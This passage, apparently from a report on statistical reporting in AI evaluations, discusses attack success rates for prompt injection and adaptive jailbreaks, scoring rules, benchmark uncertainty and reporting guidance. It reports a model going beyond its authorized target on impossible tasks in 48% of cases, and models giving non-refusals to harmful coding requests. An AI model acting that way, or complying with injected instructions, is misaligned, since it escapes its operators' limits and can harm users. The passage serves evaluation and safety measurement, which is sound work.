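| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Fable 5.1's overall figure of 1.0% hides a large difference between uses. With 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 4.1% of the time when the model used a computer's graphical interface, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% with other tools. For a company that deploys the model to click through websites, the relevant rate is 4.1%.

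Anthropic also gives the raw counts, which make the result easier to judge. When Anthropic's filters flag a request as possibly dangerous, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Attackers succeeded in four of the 5,471 trials that Fable 5.1 handled itself and in one of the 1,653 that Opus 4.8 handled. Anthropic concludes that handing over requests doesn't weaken security. The Opus 4.8 result is weak evidence for that, because one success in 1,653 trials is compatible with a true rate as high as 0.34%, about five times the rate observed for Fable 5.1. The results for Fable 5 support the conclusion better, with attack success rates of 1.13% for requests handed over and 1.43% for the rest.

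Those last two percentages, 1.13% and 1.43%, are both higher than the single-attempt rate of 0.6% that the table gives for Fable 5. Any average of the two would lie between them, so the two calculations must select or weight the trials differently. For example, one might weight every trial equally and the other every scenario. Either choice is defensible, but a reader who wants to reuse the numbers needs to know which method produced each one.

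OpenAI scores its multi-turn jailbreak and prompt injection tests differently. In the jailbreak test, the attacker adapts to the model's replies, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. This is pass^k applied to the defender, so passing gets harder as n grows. For prompt injection, OpenAI averages over queries and reports that resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. That average doesn't show how much an attacker could gain by trying repeatedly.

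OpenAI's 99.79% and Anthropic's 0.1% do not allow a fair comparison of the companies, because the attacks and protections differ. Gray Swan tested the Claude models with Anthropic's blocking filters on. It also chose attacks that worked against many models, and Anthropic reports only on models that the competitions had not targeted, since attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than its rivals.

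Third-party summaries can omit what an attempt count means. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, lists a success rate of 0.41% for attacks on Fable 5 in coding tasks, with the note "200 attempts/scenario". An attacker who makes 200 independent attempts succeeds about 56% of the time if 0.41% is the chance per attempt, but only 0.41% of the time if it is the chance of success within 200 attempts. Adding "per attempt" or "within 200 attempts" would remove the ambiguity.

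### Headline scores and leaderboards

Launch announcements reach far more people than system cards and usually contain less detail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard math problems, and 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3. Variation between runs matters little for scores this high. On a 100-question test with an expected score of 98%, the standard deviation of the score across runs can't exceed 1.4 points.

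The same announcement describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it is authorized to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. The improvement is clear, but how strong the evidence from the 0% result is depends on the number of cases. The system card is more careful than the announcement. OpenAI revised it on 9 September to add that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

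Some leaderboards publish intervals. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) describes AA-3D, on which models build interactive three-dimensional scenes for 55 tasks. Elo, a rating system from chess, converts wins and losses into points. Claude Fable 5.2 had 1,271 points, with a 95% interval of 1,246 to 1,297. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had 1,204, with an interval of 1,176 to 1,232, and Claude Opus 5.5 had 1,202. Fable's interval is entirely above Sonnet's, so its lead is real by this measure, and it corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons on the usual Elo scale. Sonnet's two-point lead over Opus is too small to show which of the two is better.

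A report that publishes an interval should also state which sources of uncertainty it covers. An Elo interval may cover only the uncertainty from the limited number of comparisons, and not from the choice of the 55 tasks or the chance that a model would build a better or worse scene on another attempt. EconoTimes adds that the leaderboard doesn't show when Fable's evaluation ran. The date can matter for a commercial model because the provider may change the hardware or software behind it.

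METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This definition makes clear how results are aggregated, but the 50% doesn't show whether the model tends to complete the same half of the tasks every time or to complete each task in about half of its attempts. Someone who wants to give the model a particular task needs to know how reliably it completes that task.

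The UK AI Security Institute's December test of a simulated company network, discussed in the previous section, shows how little space fuller disclosure takes. In a few lines, EconoTimes gave the number of tests, the number of successes and the reason one test was lost. The short abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the cyber safeguards were off.

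### What official guidance asks for

In January 2026 the US standards agency NIST released a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST AI 800-2), on automated benchmark tests of language models. It covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST describes the practices as voluntary and invited comments on the draft until 31 March.

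The draft lists the number of trials per question among the scoring settings and presents it mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. In their comment on the draft, Princeton University researchers ask that repeated trials instead be a basic requirement of the protocol. They also ask evaluators to publish the variance of each task's results across runs, and to avoid presenting a single run as proof that a model can do something reliably.

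The two positions suit different goals. An evaluator who only wants to estimate average accuracy on a wide population of questions has to choose between new questions and repeated runs, and new questions are often the better use of the budget. But adding new questions can't show whether a model gives the same result twice, so an evaluator who makes any claim about reliability needs at least two runs of the same questions, whatever the budget. The Princeton researchers' case is strongest for agents that will work without supervision.

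They also ask for two things that a mean and a standard error can't provide. The first is a report of the worst outcomes and how severe the failures were, since an agent that rarely fails but deletes a database when it does may be worse than one that often makes harmless mistakes. The second is published transcripts. The researchers read the full records of a customer-service test and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in every model, which the accuracy scores had not shown.

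The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, the July 2026 guidance that the first section introduced, builds on the NIST draft and goes into more detail about what to write down. Besides running several trials per question and documenting the temperature, evaluators should:

- record the number of trials and justify the sampling settings
- state both the metric and the rule for combining answers, such as an average, pass@k or a majority vote
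- report uncertainty, for example as a standard error or confidence interval
- choose averages to describe typical performance and worst-case figures to assess risk
- keep full logs, with the model version, the provider and the version of the test code
- say whether safeguards were on or off.

Under the guidance, evaluators should also improve their prompts on one set of questions and report results on another. This keeps lucky runs from inflating the score. Suppose an evaluator tries five equally good prompts on model A, running each once on the same 100 questions. Single runs have a standard deviation of 4.6 points, so the highest of the five scores will be about 5 points too high on average, and reporting it would make chance look like skill in writing prompts.

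Separating the tuning questions from the test questions makes the final score less precise, because it is based on fewer questions. As a starting point, the network suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test, but notes that the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages. On a 100-question benchmark, that might leave 25 questions for the final test, and model A's standard error after one run would double to 9.2 points. A report should therefore state how many questions the score is based on, since this can be much smaller than the size of the benchmark.

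The network recommends agreeing on methods before collecting any data. As earlier sections showed, the same five answers per question can give model A a score anywhere from 17% to nearly 100%, depending on the scoring rule. An evaluator who chooses the rule after collecting the answers can pick whichever score suits their argument.

The guidance does not cover tests of agents, tests in which people try to break safeguards, or tests of how a model tends to behave. Rare failures do the most damage in these areas, which account for every row in the table of safety tests above. The guidance says that many of its practices also apply to agents, and the network refers evaluators to other work on agents, including the Princeton group's research.

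Neither NIST's draft nor the network's document is binding. The closest thing to a legal requirement is the safety and security chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The network notes that Appendix 3 of that chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Signing the code is voluntary, but it helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding on developers of the most powerful models. Anthropic lists the code among the regimes its compliance framework covers.

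Reproducibility implies some attention to repeated runs, even where a rule doesn't mention them. Suppose a developer reports 70% and a regulator's own run gives 64%. For model A, a 6-point gap between two single runs of 100 questions is unremarkable, since the difference has a standard deviation of 6.5 points. For model B, the same gap would mean that something in the test had changed. Without knowing the within-question variance, the regulator can't tell whether it has reproduced the result.

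### The cost of repeating long tasks

The main argument against routine repetition is its cost. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks commercial models, reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* that each task in its Intelligence Index costs $26.54 and takes about 44 minutes with Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting. At that rate, one run of 100 tasks would cost about $2,650 and five runs about $13,300. Time is less of an obstacle because tasks can run in parallel. A large developer can easily pay this, but a university group that wants to compare ten models may not be able to. The network accepts that outside evaluators often have limited resources and calls it an open question whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice.

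A stronger objection to extra runs than their cost is that they reduce only one part of the uncertainty. As the earlier section on error bars showed, this part is often the smaller one when the goal is to estimate accuracy on new questions. Extra runs also don't fix a faulty grader, a misconfigured test or simulated people who behave unlike real ones. An evaluator with a fixed budget may improve the evaluation more by reading transcripts for a day than by paying for a third run.

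Even where these arguments justify fewer runs, reports should state how many were done. Evaluators can easily write "one run" beside a score. They can just as easily publish the marks they already have for each question, which lets others make paired comparisons between models.

Evaluators can also measure variation by rerunning only some of the tasks. Running a random 20 of the 100 tasks a second time would cost about $530 more at the price above. For a model with a within-question variance of 0.10, about four of the 20 marks should change, give or take two. That is too rough for a precise error bar, but it is easily enough to distinguish extreme cases such as model A, which should show about eight changes, and model B, which should show none.

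The choice of what to rerun must be random, because rerunning only the failures inflates the score, even if some of them were due to bad luck. If model A gets 70 of 100 questions right and the evaluator gives it another try at the other 30, it will answer about 21 of those correctly and finish with 91%. The evaluator would then be reporting pass@2 as accuracy. A rerun is fair when a fault outside the model's control stopped the attempt, provided that the evaluator applies the same rule to attempts that were going well and reports how many attempts it replaced.

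How many times to run a test depends on the decision it informs. Repetition is worthwhile when two models have close scores, when a score lies near a threshold that triggers stricter safeguards, or when an agent will repeat the same work unsupervised. Evaluators have little reason not to repeat short tests. Anthropic ran each of its 122 coding-agent prompts ten times, and a refusal usually takes far less computing than a finished task.

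### A reporting template

The table shows a template filled in for models A and B after five runs of the same 100 questions. A's results are invented but typical of a model with a 70% chance of answering each question correctly.

| Item | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model and settings | Exact version, provider and dates; temperature 1; limit of 8,000 tokens per answer; no tools | Same |
| Questions | 100 scored, none used to choose the prompt | Same |
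| Runs | 5, fixed in advance; 500 answers, none missing or replaced | Same |
| Grader | Exact match with an answer key | Same |
| Aggregation rule | Average of all marks | Same |
| Score | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Score on each run | 65, 75, 68, 73, 69 | 70, 70, 70, 70, 70 |
| Within-question variance | 0.21 | 0 |
| Between-question variance | 0 | 0.21 |
| 95% interval, these questions | 66.0% to 74.0% | 70% (no variation seen) |
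| 95% interval, new questions | 66.0% to 74.0% | 61.0% to 79.0% |
| Questions with 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 right answers | 0, 3, 13, 32, 35, 17 | 30, 0, 0, 0, 0, 70 |
| Worst case | 83 questions wrong at least once, none every time | 30 questions wrong every time |

An evaluator who reports only one of the two intervals should say which one. The estimate of A's between-question variance was just below zero in this sample, which can happen when the true value is small. The usual practice is to report such an estimate as zero.

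The row that counts right answers per question is the most useful one to add to current reports. A reader can use it to calculate, without further runs, that model A has a pass@2 of about 91%, a pass^2 of about 49% and a pass^5 of 17%. Calculating a majority-vote score also requires the extracted answers, which the evaluator can publish in a separate file with the marks for each question. A crowded comparison table can use a shorter form, such as "70.0% ± 4.0 (95%, new questions; average of 5 runs of 100 questions)".

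Reports on safety tests should put the worst-case row first. In Anthropic's coding-agent test, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the time, so about 59 of its 610 answers to harmful requests were not refusals. Those 59 answers could all have come from six of the 61 requests, which the developer could then study and fix, or each could have come from a different request.
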